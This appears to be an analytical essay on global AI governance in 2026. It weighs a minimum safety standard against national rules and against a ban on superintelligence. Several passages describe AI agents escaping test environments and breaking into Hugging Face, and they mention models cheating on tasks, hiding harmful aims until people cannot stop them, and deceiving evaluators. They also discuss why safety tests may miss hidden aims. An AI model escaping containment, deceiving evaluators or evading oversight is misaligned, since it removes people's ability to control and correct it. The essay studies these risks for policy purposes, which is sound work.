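Every step in that example would take the company time and money, to prevent a kind of attack that no AI model is known to have made possible. Opponents of a global minimum make two arguments. The first is that national governments should set the rules for AI, because they can change them more easily and answer to voters. The second is that law should respond to harm that has actually happened. Someone who accepts only one of these arguments might want strict testing under national law, or light rules that are the same everywhere. But both are arguments against imposing a single set of requirements on every developer now.

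### The American position

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and would monitor it through the Department of Justice, Arab News reported. He also said American government documents would now call AI "superintelligence", a word researchers normally reserve for systems far more capable than people.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained the reasoning to the Security Council the next day. He said that Americans' representatives will legislate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) reported his argument that nobody can effectively regulate a technology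 they do not yet fully understand. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to cooperate by sharing best practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

A serious argument for national rules is that countries can learn from each other's mistakes. Suppose twenty countries try different rules for frontier AI. A bad rule does its damage in one country, and the other nineteen can see this and avoid copying it. If all twenty adopt the same bad rule, they have nothing to compare it with. The argument is weaker against a minimum standard than against full harmonisation, because countries could still try stricter rules. But they could not try laxer ones, which may sometimes be right for a technology this new.

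Treaties also change slowly. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required every moving vehicle to have a driver, and the amendment that allowed fully automated driving took effect only in 2022. Governments can avoid much of this delay by keeping technical detail out of the treaty. In civil aviation, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can change safety standards by a two-thirds vote, without a new treaty. But the more easily a council can change a rule, the less say national parliaments have over it. Voters who dislike a national law can vote out the politicians who passed it, but they have no such power over an international council.

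The American government does not always follow its own principle. In January 2026 Kratsios told a House subcommittee that the government was defending American companies from stifling foreign regulation, according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*. Yet elected representatives passed the EU's AI Act for their own people. At the same hearing he defended Trump's order against state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of laws favours large, wealthy companies, but a patchwork of national laws would also favour them.

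Washington is still open to some agreements. Mike Waltz, its ambassador to the UN, opposes any "throttle" on American innovators but has endorsed narrow understandings with China, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *US envoy warns against AI 'throttle' amid China rivalry*. The two governments have also discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, Arab News reported. The dispute is therefore mainly over common duties for developers. Kratsios fears that international dialogue will lead to such duties, and Anews' *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence* (2026) quotes his concern that it will "drift towards" global governance.

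### The Carolina Principles

Three weeks before those speeches, the United States persuaded every G20 member, including China and Russia, to endorse a text close to its own view. Ministers agreed on the text, the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September. The principles are not binding, and G20 leaders are due to consider them at their December summit in Florida (Eastland, *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*).

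*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), from the G20 ministers, asks members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", while leaving room for international discussions. Under the principles, governments should apply their existing rules for sectors such as medicine or transport where they fit. New rules should cover only problems that the existing ones cannot handle. Governments should also count what people lose when a useful technology arrives late or never. Cooperation between countries, including sharing best practice, is voluntary.

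This is sensible for most uses of AI. A medical regulator knows far more about wrong diagnoses than a new AI agency would. But a frontier model doesn't belong to one sector, and no transport or medical regulator is responsible for an agent that escapes from a test and attacks another company. Loss of control looks like the sort of gap for which the ministers allow new rules. American aviation officials filled a smaller gap of this kind in 2016, when they wrote separate rules for commercial drones because the rules for aircraft with a pilot on board suited them badly.

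The principles do not mention AI by name or ask countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, although Eastland and InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) both reported that request. In the accompanying ministerial statement, the G20 (2026) does discuss AI, and affirms that consumers will decide through free competition which models best meet their needs. Competition can serve consumers on price and quality, but it does a poor job of protecting strangers from danger, because the person who buys the model does not bear most of the risk.

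Support for the principles is weak evidence of opposition to a minimum standard. Britain endorsed them and is also planning the Manchester Compact. InfoCom reported that Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, spoke in favour of innovation at Chapel Hill but also called for close international coordination against new threats from AI.

### What premature rules could cost

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, puts the American lead over China at six to nine months and thinks overregulation could lose it, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. If only American companies observed Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and their progress stopped completely while they waited, each generation of models would use up between about a fifth and a half of that lead. This is a strong reason not to impose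 the wait on American companies alone, and equally a reason to want a rule that Chinese companies must obey too. Sacks's concern therefore counts against a global minimum only if China would refuse it or cheat.

Early rules can also regulate the wrong things. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, it sorted systems by their intended use and included no special duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and legislators had to add those duties before they could finish the law. They could do so because the law was still a draft. Changing a treaty already in force among 150 countries would probably have taken much longer.

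The losses from delay are hard to see. If a hypothetical treatment would save 100,000 lives a year and a rule delayed it by three months, about 25,000 people would die who would otherwise have lived, and their families would never learn that the rule was responsible. Officials get blamed for approving dangerous products, but usually not for delaying good ones. Most proposals for a minimum standard would cause smaller losses than a general restriction on AI, because they apply to new frontier models and let people keep using existing ones. A long halt on frontier development would cause much larger losses.

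### Regulating demonstrated harm

Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips used to train frontier models. At Chapel Hill he advised governments to "regulate practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm, because the technology is still in its formative stages. According to Eastland, he also said companies should be responsible for making their products safe. Nvidia would earn less if rules slowed its customers down, but people without that financial interest hold the same view.

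Supporters of this approach argue that a legislature trying to prevent every disaster people can imagine would mostly be guessing. After an accident, investigators can find out which safeguard failed and what a better one would cost. American drug law developed this way. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In 1960 an official used that law to hold back thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

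This history also supports a global minimum standard. After one drug killed people, Congress required evidence of safety for every new drug, without waiting for proof that it had harmed anyone. Supporters of a minimum standard want the same arrangement for AI without deaths having to come first.

Lawsuits are the usual way to hold companies responsible for actual harm, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion that caused a $10 trillion disaster could pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the disaster. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, objected to leaving safety to the companies for a different reason. He told the UN Security Council that protecting people is the first duty of government and that governments cannot outsource it, according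 to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case for the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will spread gradually and that people can stay in control of it. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

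They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A model may improve within months, but hospitals, banks and power companies take years or decades to change how they work, especially where a mistake could kill someone. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have time to find its faults while the stakes are still limited.

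Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power. Even a very capable system can do little if people withhold money, permissions and access from it. Engineers in other fields already have ways to limit a system's power, such as giving each program only the access it needs, monitoring what it does, and building in automatic cut-outs.

They conclude that governments should prefer resilience to non-proliferation. Non-proliferation means keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands, for example by licensing developers or forbidding open-weight releases. They think it would be very hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling. It would also concentrate power in the companies that still had permission and leave everyone dependent on the same few models. If a dangerous model leaked anyway, a society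 that had relied on restriction would have few other defences.

Resilience means making society harder to harm with AI, regardless of who built the model. To guard against biological weapons, a government could have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA and could work to detect outbreaks sooner. To guard against hacking, it could help hospitals and water companies use AI to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers find them. These measures work even against models from countries that never join an agreement, which no minimum standard can do.

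A minimum standard allows anyone who meets its conditions to develop a model, so it differs from non-proliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour incident reporting, transparency and whistleblower protection as ways for governments to learn what the risks are. They disagree most with supporters of a minimum standard over licensing and open-weight models. If keeping a model's parameters private is the only safeguard that meets the standard, the standard becomes a form of non-proliferation.

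The incidents of 2026 weaken one part of the essay's case. Slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face from the attack, since most of the activity came from a research model that nobody outside OpenAI had adopted. OpenAI was also using restricted access and monitoring, two of the controls the essay relies on, and both failed. The aftermath fits the essay's case better, because Hugging Face investigated the intrusion with an open-weight model that a non-proliferation policy might have restricted.

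### What the United States has done

American policy is less hands-off than the speeches suggest. In June 2026 the government halted two of Anthropic's models for security reasons, InfoCom reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days and complains that the country has no option between those two extremes.

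The June order is good evidence that a national government can act without waiting for a treaty, and that its action can reach users everywhere. It also complicates the argument from sovereignty. Four months earlier, the American adviser Michael Kratsios had urged other countries to seek sovereignty by rapidly adopting the best technology available (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He offered American help, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. A ministry in another country that took this advice and built its services on one of the two models would have lost them for 18 days because of a decision its own voters had no say in.

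However, the White House relies mostly on voluntary testing before release. Kratsios told the Security Council that the White House had worked with the leading laboratories on evaluating new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and clarified which existing laws the authorities can use against harmful AI, MeriTalk reported. The voluntary code that executives signed with Trump in September follows the same approach. A code like this is quick to write and revise, but it depends on companies keeping their word, which many of the Seoul signatories failed to do.

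By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for stronger measures on frontier AI, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What distinguishes it |
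|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

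Any of these would give the United States the kind of national rule that Kratsios recommends to others. But Trump says the country needs no new AI-specific regulation, 444 reported, and he could veto a bill. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, more than twice as long as models took to make their recent leap on AISI's cyber ranges. National legislation is slow too, although a global rule would probably be slower.

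### How likely is a catastrophe?

The drawbacks of early rules matter more if the danger is remote, but some people who work on AI safety think it is close. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, the Center for AI Safety reported in September. Hubinger considers today's models low-risk.

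Wider groups of researchers have given lower figures on average. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group of respondents answered a question about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. An outcome can't be less likely than one of the ways it could happen, so the wording changed the answer considerably. The survey came before all the incidents of 2026, and the same people might answer differently now.

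In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI specialists in the same tournament. The two groups exchanged arguments for months but barely changed their estimates. The UN scientific panel does not give a numerical estimate. Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* summarised the panel's finding as a "slight but real" potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

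Sceptics have several reasons for their low figures. An AI system would have to get through many separate barriers to kill millions of people. People who expect disaster are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so a poll of that field will overstate how worried experts in general are. The reverse may be true of people who build AI products. Human beings are numerous and widely scattered, which makes them hard to wipe out. That is a reason to doubt extinction, but not a disaster that kills a million people.

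Trump gave a worse reason at the UN, saying that the people now warning about AI had once claimed global warming would kill everyone within twelve years. Boston 25 News pointed out that the UN climate report he had in mind contains no such claim. Even if some of those people had exaggerated, that would show little about whether an AI model can help make a virus.

### Why nobody can check the estimates

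Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to test them against or base them on. People can test a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain by checking whether it rained on about one in ten of the days she gave that forecast. Nobody can test an extinction estimate this way, since human extinction has never happened and would leave no one to check. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from the record of similar houses, but there is no record of similar civilisations that have built advanced AI.

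Waiting would not settle the question quickly either. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe over the next ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, and you think they are equally likely to be right. The first expert then gives a safe decade a 90% chance, and the second gives it 99.9%. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, your probability that the second expert is right should rise only from 50% to 0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.9), or about 53%.

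Forecasters do have a record on short-term questions, because participants in the 2022 tournament also predicted progress in AI, and by 2025 the institute could check some of those predictions. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had expected progress to be too slow, the superforecasters more so. This is a reason to trust their low estimates of risk somewhat less, but the institute found no clear link between how accurate people had been on the short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected.

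The separate steps towards a disaster are easier to test than the disaster itself. An expert who thought loss of control very unlikely because agents would not break out of a test environment should have raised her estimate in July 2026, but one who thought it very unlikely because agents would struggle to survive outside a developer's computers had much less reason to do so.

### What a hundredfold difference changes

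Altman considers both 10% and 0.1% unacceptable, but the difference still matters a great deal when governments decide how much to spend on safety. A requirement is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the catastrophe over some period, r is the share of that probability which the requirement removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the requirement over the same period. The table shows the highest cost worth paying for a requirement that removes a tenth of the risk. It values each life at $10 million, which is roughly the range that American regulators use, and leaves out other losses.

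| Probability of the catastrophe | If it kills one million people | If it kills everyone (about 8.2 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | $820 trillion |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $8.2 trillion |

Testing, security and incident reporting for a dozen companies might cost several hundred million dollars. That would be worth spending to prevent a disaster that kills a million people, whether its probability is 10% or 0.1%. A halt on frontier development that delayed benefits worth $1 trillion a year by one month would cost about $83 billion, which is a good bargain at 10% and a very bad one at 0.1%. People who disagree a hundredfold about the risk could therefore still agree on cheap requirements.

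If the calculation includes extinction, even the lower probability seems to justify almost any expense. Sceptics distrust this reasoning because anyone could use it to justify an enormous sacrifice, by describing a terrible enough outcome and giving it a small probability that nobody can check. The value of r is also as uncertain as p. If a rule drove development to careless countries or concentrated it in one company, r could be negative, and a larger catastrophe would then make the rule look worse.

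### When the first disaster cannot be undone

The most important reply to Huang is that waiting for actual harm works only if people can recover from the first case and learn from it. Congress could respond to the poisonings of 1937 because they had stopped, but a contagious virus could keep spreading while governments drafted a law to prevent the next one.

Defenders of the proven-harm approach answer that smaller warnings usually come before disasters. A group that tries to make a pathogen will probably fail several times first, as Aum Shinrikyo did, and some AI agents will probably escape and be caught before any can escape for good. Governments can act on those early cases. On this reading, Huang's principle supports part of a minimum standard. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did practical and actual harm, so a government could require secure test environments and reports of escapes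 without regulating anything hypothetical.

The answer works much less well for biological weapons, where the only warnings so far are test scores and laboratory trials, and there could be no others until an attack succeeds. The answer also assumes that people notice the small cases and understand them, which OpenAI's staff failed to do for weeks.

Governments that wait may also write bad rules in the shock after a disaster. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear power stations and burned more coal instead. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Opponents of precaution often cite this, rightly, as an example of excessive caution. But Germany was reacting to an accident that had already happened, so the example also suggests that governments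 should decide on their response while they are calm.

Sceptics can reply that some precautions are also hard to reverse. An agency that licensed frontier models would be difficult to abolish, and a government could use it to protect favoured companies or silence critics. A rule with an expiry date would reduce this danger, because legislators would have to look at the new evidence before renewing it.

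### Developers in other countries

Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* makes the other main reply, that guarding its sovereignty does not protect a country from a pandemic someone starts abroad with the help of AI. National rules bind a country's own developers, and most countries have no frontier developer.

Supporters of national rules can answer that nearly all of these companies are in the United States and China. If both countries regulated their own companies well, people elsewhere would get most of the protection without any global standard, as the worldwide effect of the June order suggests. Regulators of a large market can also set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell there, as the EU's AI Act does for American developers. A global minimum would have the same gap wherever a country refused to join or did not enforce it, so every government needs good defences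 in any case.

For Americans this is a fairly strong answer. Almost everyone else would depend on laws made in Washington and Beijing, which fits poorly with an argument about sovereignty and accountability to voters. Conditions on market access also do nothing about an agent that nobody is selling, such as the one that got into the Australian government's website. Good defences are expensive, and the poorest countries have few specialists to run them.

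Governments need some common rules even to share best practice well. If one government counts only injuries as AI incidents and another counts every escape from a test environment, neither can tell from the other's figures whose approach is safer. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Governments could adopt both and still leave every safety requirement to national law.

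## The case that a minimum standard is not enough

Other critics think that even a minimum standard enforced in every country would permit too much. They want nobody to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. A minimum standard works only if developers can recognise a dangerous system and make it safe before it does harm. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, they argue, no test can show that one is safe.

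The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a member of Britain's upper house, urged his government to lead the effort. The Montreal researcher David Krueger thinks that merely slowing down, as Amodei proposes, won't prevent a disaster, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* (2026).

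### Why a test might not be enough

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, make the most detailed case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They point out that nobody can adjust a model's parameters by hand to give it a particular goal, or predict with certainty what it will do in a situation unlike its training.

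Testers cannot create the situation that matters most, in which people can no longer stop the system, without taking the risk they want to measure. A system with harmful aims would also have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper first prepared for the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, argues that certifying a model would require a complete list of dangerous abilities and a reliable test for each, and that testers have neither. It adds that even when a test finds a danger, developers have no proven way to remove it.

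Some people who build frontier models accept much of this. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reported. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Anthropic is still building more capable models, so one can accept the premise and still reject the ban.

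Scher and colleagues don't claim to prove that alignment will fail, but they point out that developers have not solved easier problems, such as stopping users from talking a model into forbidden answers or stopping models from cheating on tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that alignment will succeed, although methods could improve. Their argument does not depend on certainty, because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

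### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty that defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can predict how much training would produce such a system, so the treaty restricts the computation, chips and research that developers would need to build one.

| Operations used to train a new model | Rule |
|---|---|
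| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The draft's upper limit on computation is a hundredth of California's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times as much as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

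Chips are the easiest ingredient to count. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites open to inspectors. Sixteen of these chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach the forbidden level of 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use. But a hundred chips could reach that level in about four months, and even by the proposal's own account, clusters smaller than that may be quite hard to find.

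The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. The authors say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that the other limits would not last without it. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

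The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. Inspectors would watch chip factories and data centres, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. Any member could ask for an inspection of a suspected site, and if the council agreed unanimously, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Either of the two countries most able to cheat could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The agreement would rely on each country's intelligence services to make up for this.

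Under the draft, a country that broke the rules would first face sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb its data centres, and members would be asked not to treat such an attack as an act of war. A country could leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters.

The halt could last for decades. The proposal is to lift it once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years, experts agree that their methods work, and countries have set up a single, internationally monitored project to go ahead cautiously. Miotti would let an international laboratory of this kind work above the limit from the start.

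Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for the treaty they propose. They suggest starting with hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, then adding limits as trust grows. Scher and colleagues also judged that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research themselves, so controlling training would be enough. That is much harder to assume now that GPT-6.2 Astra has done original security research in AISI's tests. A treaty adopted now might also have to control how people use existing models, which they expected to be more intrusive.

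### Bans on particular uses and behaviours

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for much less. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on bans that they can verify and enforce, while development otherwise continues. The organisers describe such bans as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. They don't endorse any particular ban, but they give examples of two kinds:

- Bans on uses apply to what people do with AI. Examples are letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and passing it off as a human being.
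- Bans on behaviours apply to what a system can do. Examples are copying itself without permission, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, and continuing to run when people try to shut it down.

Most of these bans would fit into a minimum standard, but the last one, on systems that people can't shut down, could go much further. It would also ban superintelligence if nobody can show that a superintelligence would let people shut it down.

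By July 2026 more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed the appeal to governments. They include Yoshua Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and several leading Chinese scientists. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, also signed. Signing such an appeal requires very little of a company, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, signed even though it was among the companies that had not published the safety framework they promised in Seoul.

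Governments had not reached the agreement by early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline. The organisers had hoped for at least a UN resolution or a statement by ministers that would open treaty negotiations. Some narrower commitments predate the campaign. UNESCO's members rejected the use of AI for mass surveillance in a 2021 recommendation, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

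The campaign has gained some official support. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called in September for common limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron said in November that governments should ban AI uses that endanger children, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026).

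Macron also brought together about fifty leaders, companies and researchers on 9 November to launch the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Seven companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, but the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the Red Lines campaign, considers the call too weak. The criticism is fair, since a company can promise a way to interrupt its models without accepting any limit on what it builds.

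### Trust and intrusion

Supporters of a minimum standard reply that a halt would need far more trust between rivals, because each country would have to give up the chance of a decisive advantage and believe that the other had done the same. A halt would also be much more intrusive. Inspectors would examine perhaps a dozen companies under a minimum standard, whereas the draft treaty would have them track half-million-dollar chip clusters worldwide and question scientists about their work. A government could easily misuse those powers.

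Scher and colleagues answer that their treaty is designed for countries that distrust each other, which is why it has so many inspections. A limit on training is also easier to verify than a safety requirement, because inspectors only have to establish how much computation a developer used, not whether its safeguards work. The ban on research is much harder to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method unnoticed.

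The authors think the present course poses a worse risk of misused power. If a company did learn to control a superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They note that American regulators already keep inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants. But those inspectors check how a plant handles dangerous material and don't decide which ideas a physicist may pursue.

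The provision for military force is the weakest part of the draft. A nuclear power whose data centres were bombed would probably see the attack as an act of war, whatever it had signed. The threat might deter a small country from cheating, but it would be much less credible against the two countries that matter most.

Some leaders might accept a halt if others did, as players in an assurance game would. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined, Hunt noted. But Trump rejected even Amodei's call to slow down because the United States might lose its lead over China, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*.

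### What a halt would give up

A halt would also delay any benefits more capable models could bring, which is one reason many governments prefer a standard. The leaders of Finland and Norway deliberately left any slowdown or pause out of their September call and asked for rules that would let people benefit from the technology, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

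Supporters of a halt reply that people would keep today's models and could still develop specialised ones for medicine or transport. They also argue that extinction, unlike a delay, would be permanent.

Under the cost-benefit formula from the previous section, whether a halt is worthwhile depends heavily on the risk of extinction. Suppose a halt lasts twenty years and costs $1 trillion a year in lost benefits, or $20 trillion altogether. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the halt is worth its cost if it removes about 0.25% of that risk. If the chance is 0.1%, it must remove about 25%. The real cost could be much higher than $1 trillion a year, because the benefits of AI would probably have grown during those twenty years. The halt might also remove none of the risk if governments lifted it before researchers had solved alignment.

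### A conditional halt and a ban

The strongest defense of a minimum standard is that it can include a conditional halt. Unlike a ban, which stops everyone before anyone has found a dangerous model, a conditional halt stops a developer only when its model crosses a risk threshold or it can't show that its safeguards work, and ends when the developer fixes the problem.

| | Conditional halt | Ban on superintelligence |
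|---|---|---|
| What happens by default | Development continues | Development stops |
| What changes the default | Evidence of danger, or a failure to show safety | Broad agreement that developers know how to proceed safely |
| If experts underestimate the danger | A developer may build an uncontrollable system | The ban still prevents it, if countries comply |
| If experts exaggerate the danger | One developer loses some time | Everyone may lose decades of benefits |

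If a model reaches the "critical" level of hacking ability, OpenAI's safety framework requires the company to stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, but it released the model with protections it considered sufficient. A halt is weak when the company that wants to continue also decides when it ends, so a good minimum standard would give that decision to someone else.

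Supporters of a ban would still object that a conditional halt may come too late. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, someone can steal it or use it to build a successor, or the developer can fail to contain it. Governments would then have to control every use of the model as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues also warn that more chips and secret data centres will exist by then, which would make a halt harder to enforce.

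The two approaches can lead to the same result. If nobody could make the strong case for human control that Altman wants before training, a government that enforced his rule strictly would in effect ban superintelligence. The result would depend on how much evidence the government demanded and whether it would refuse a company that had already spent billions of dollars.

### Can safety methods keep pace?

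Supporters of a minimum standard and supporters of a ban disagree mainly about whether methods for controlling AI can improve as fast as AI itself. Under a standard, disaster follows if the tests and safeguards fail on the first system that could permanently escape human control, while under a ban it follows if somebody builds that system secretly and carelessly. If the chance of that is 20%, a standard whose safeguards would fail 5% of the time is safer than a ban, even though it allows the system to exist. If the safeguards would fail half the time, the ban is safer. These numbers are invented, and they leave out developers who would evade the standard.

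Companies hope that AI systems will do much of the safety research themselves, so that safeguards improve as models do. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because a system capable enough to solve the safety problem may already be dangerous. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and it comes from models that are not close to superintelligence. Anthropic's newest models did better than Mythos 5 in simulations, but GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessors.

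Repeating one experiment on each new generation of models could give both supporters of a ban and supporters of a minimum standard a reason to change their minds. In the experiment, one team secretly trains a harmful aim into a model, and other teams try to find it. When Anthropic ran this test in 2025, three of four teams succeeded, and the fourth had less access to the model. If teams kept succeeding as models became much more capable, and could also remove the aim, supporters of a ban should become more willing to let development continue. If teams failed more often with each generation, supporters of a minimum standard should want a halt before the next one.

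Supporters of a ban could object that success with weaker models proves little about a system that can deceive its examiners. The worry is reasonable, but taken to its extreme, it would mean that no evidence could ever justify lifting the ban. Scher and colleagues avoid this by accepting a long record of success as one of their conditions for lifting it. Supporters of a minimum standard should likewise say which failures would convince them to stop. An obvious candidate is a model passing every required test and then escaping from a secure environment.

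## Can AI safety be measured well enough to set a minimum?

Passing all the required tests means little unless they measure the right thing. A minimum standard needs a quantity that inspectors in different countries can measure with the same result, and a threshold for what is acceptable. Aviation has many such standards. For example, a twin-engined airliner must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 2.4% if an engine fails during take-off, which a regulator anywhere can check.

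AI safety has no such number. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, says in its *Issue Brief* on evaluations that the science of measuring AI safety is "still relatively immature". A standard has to rely on narrower substitutes that developers and institutes can measure, such as whether a model completes a hacking exercise, how often it cheats, or how much computation went into training it.

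### What a failed attempt proves

A capability evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do. It can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but not that it is unable to, because someone else might succeed with the same model by using different instructions, better tools or more computing time.

In March 2026 AISI published tests of seven models on simulated company networks. When its researchers let agents use 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) instead of 10 million, the agents got up to 59% further. AISI later reported that raising token limits also changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. Two countries that set different limits could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold.

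Testers who don't know a model well may also underestimate it. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic admitted its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks with external tools. A government institute with a few weeks of access could easily have the same problem.

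Test results also depend on chance. If a model fails a task in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with ten attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

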